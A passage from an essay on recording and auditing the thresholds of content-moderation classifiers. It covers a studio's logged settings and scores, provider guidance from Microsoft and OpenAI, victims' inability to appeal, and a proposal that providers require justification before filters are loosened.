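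| Action | Block the message and let the player ask for a review |
| Next review | September 4, or sooner if the provider updates the classifier |

If a threat gets through in May, an investigator can start with its score. A score of low or above means the filter should have blocked the message, so the studio's software failed. A score of safe points to the classifier, and the provider has to explain why it graded a threat that way. If somebody had moved the setting back to medium in April without recording it, the missing entry would be evidence. This requires the studio to keep the scores as well as the settings, though it can delete old scores to protect players' privacy.

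Microsoft already recommends much of the work needed for such a record. It advises customers to run their own tests, check whether errors fall more heavily on some groups, and give people a clear way to report mistakes. Customers can ignore this advice and still choose any of the ordinary thresholds.

Users also need a way to contest decisions. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI describes an appeal process for people whose accounts it has banned. But an appeal helps only someone who knows a decision has gone against them. The target of a threat can't appeal when a filter lets the threat through, and may not know the product has a filter.

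A record doesn't make a bad threshold acceptable. The gossip forum could write down its cutoff of 0.33, its reasons and its owner's name, and threats would still reach the victims. The record would show a court or regulator that the forum had counted its own losses but not the victims'. Section 230 might still prevent an American court from acting.

Providers could make these records much more common. When customers apply to turn off its main filters, Microsoft could ask them to attach the test results, the reason and the name of the person responsible. It could ask anyone who loosens a filter beyond the default for a shorter version.
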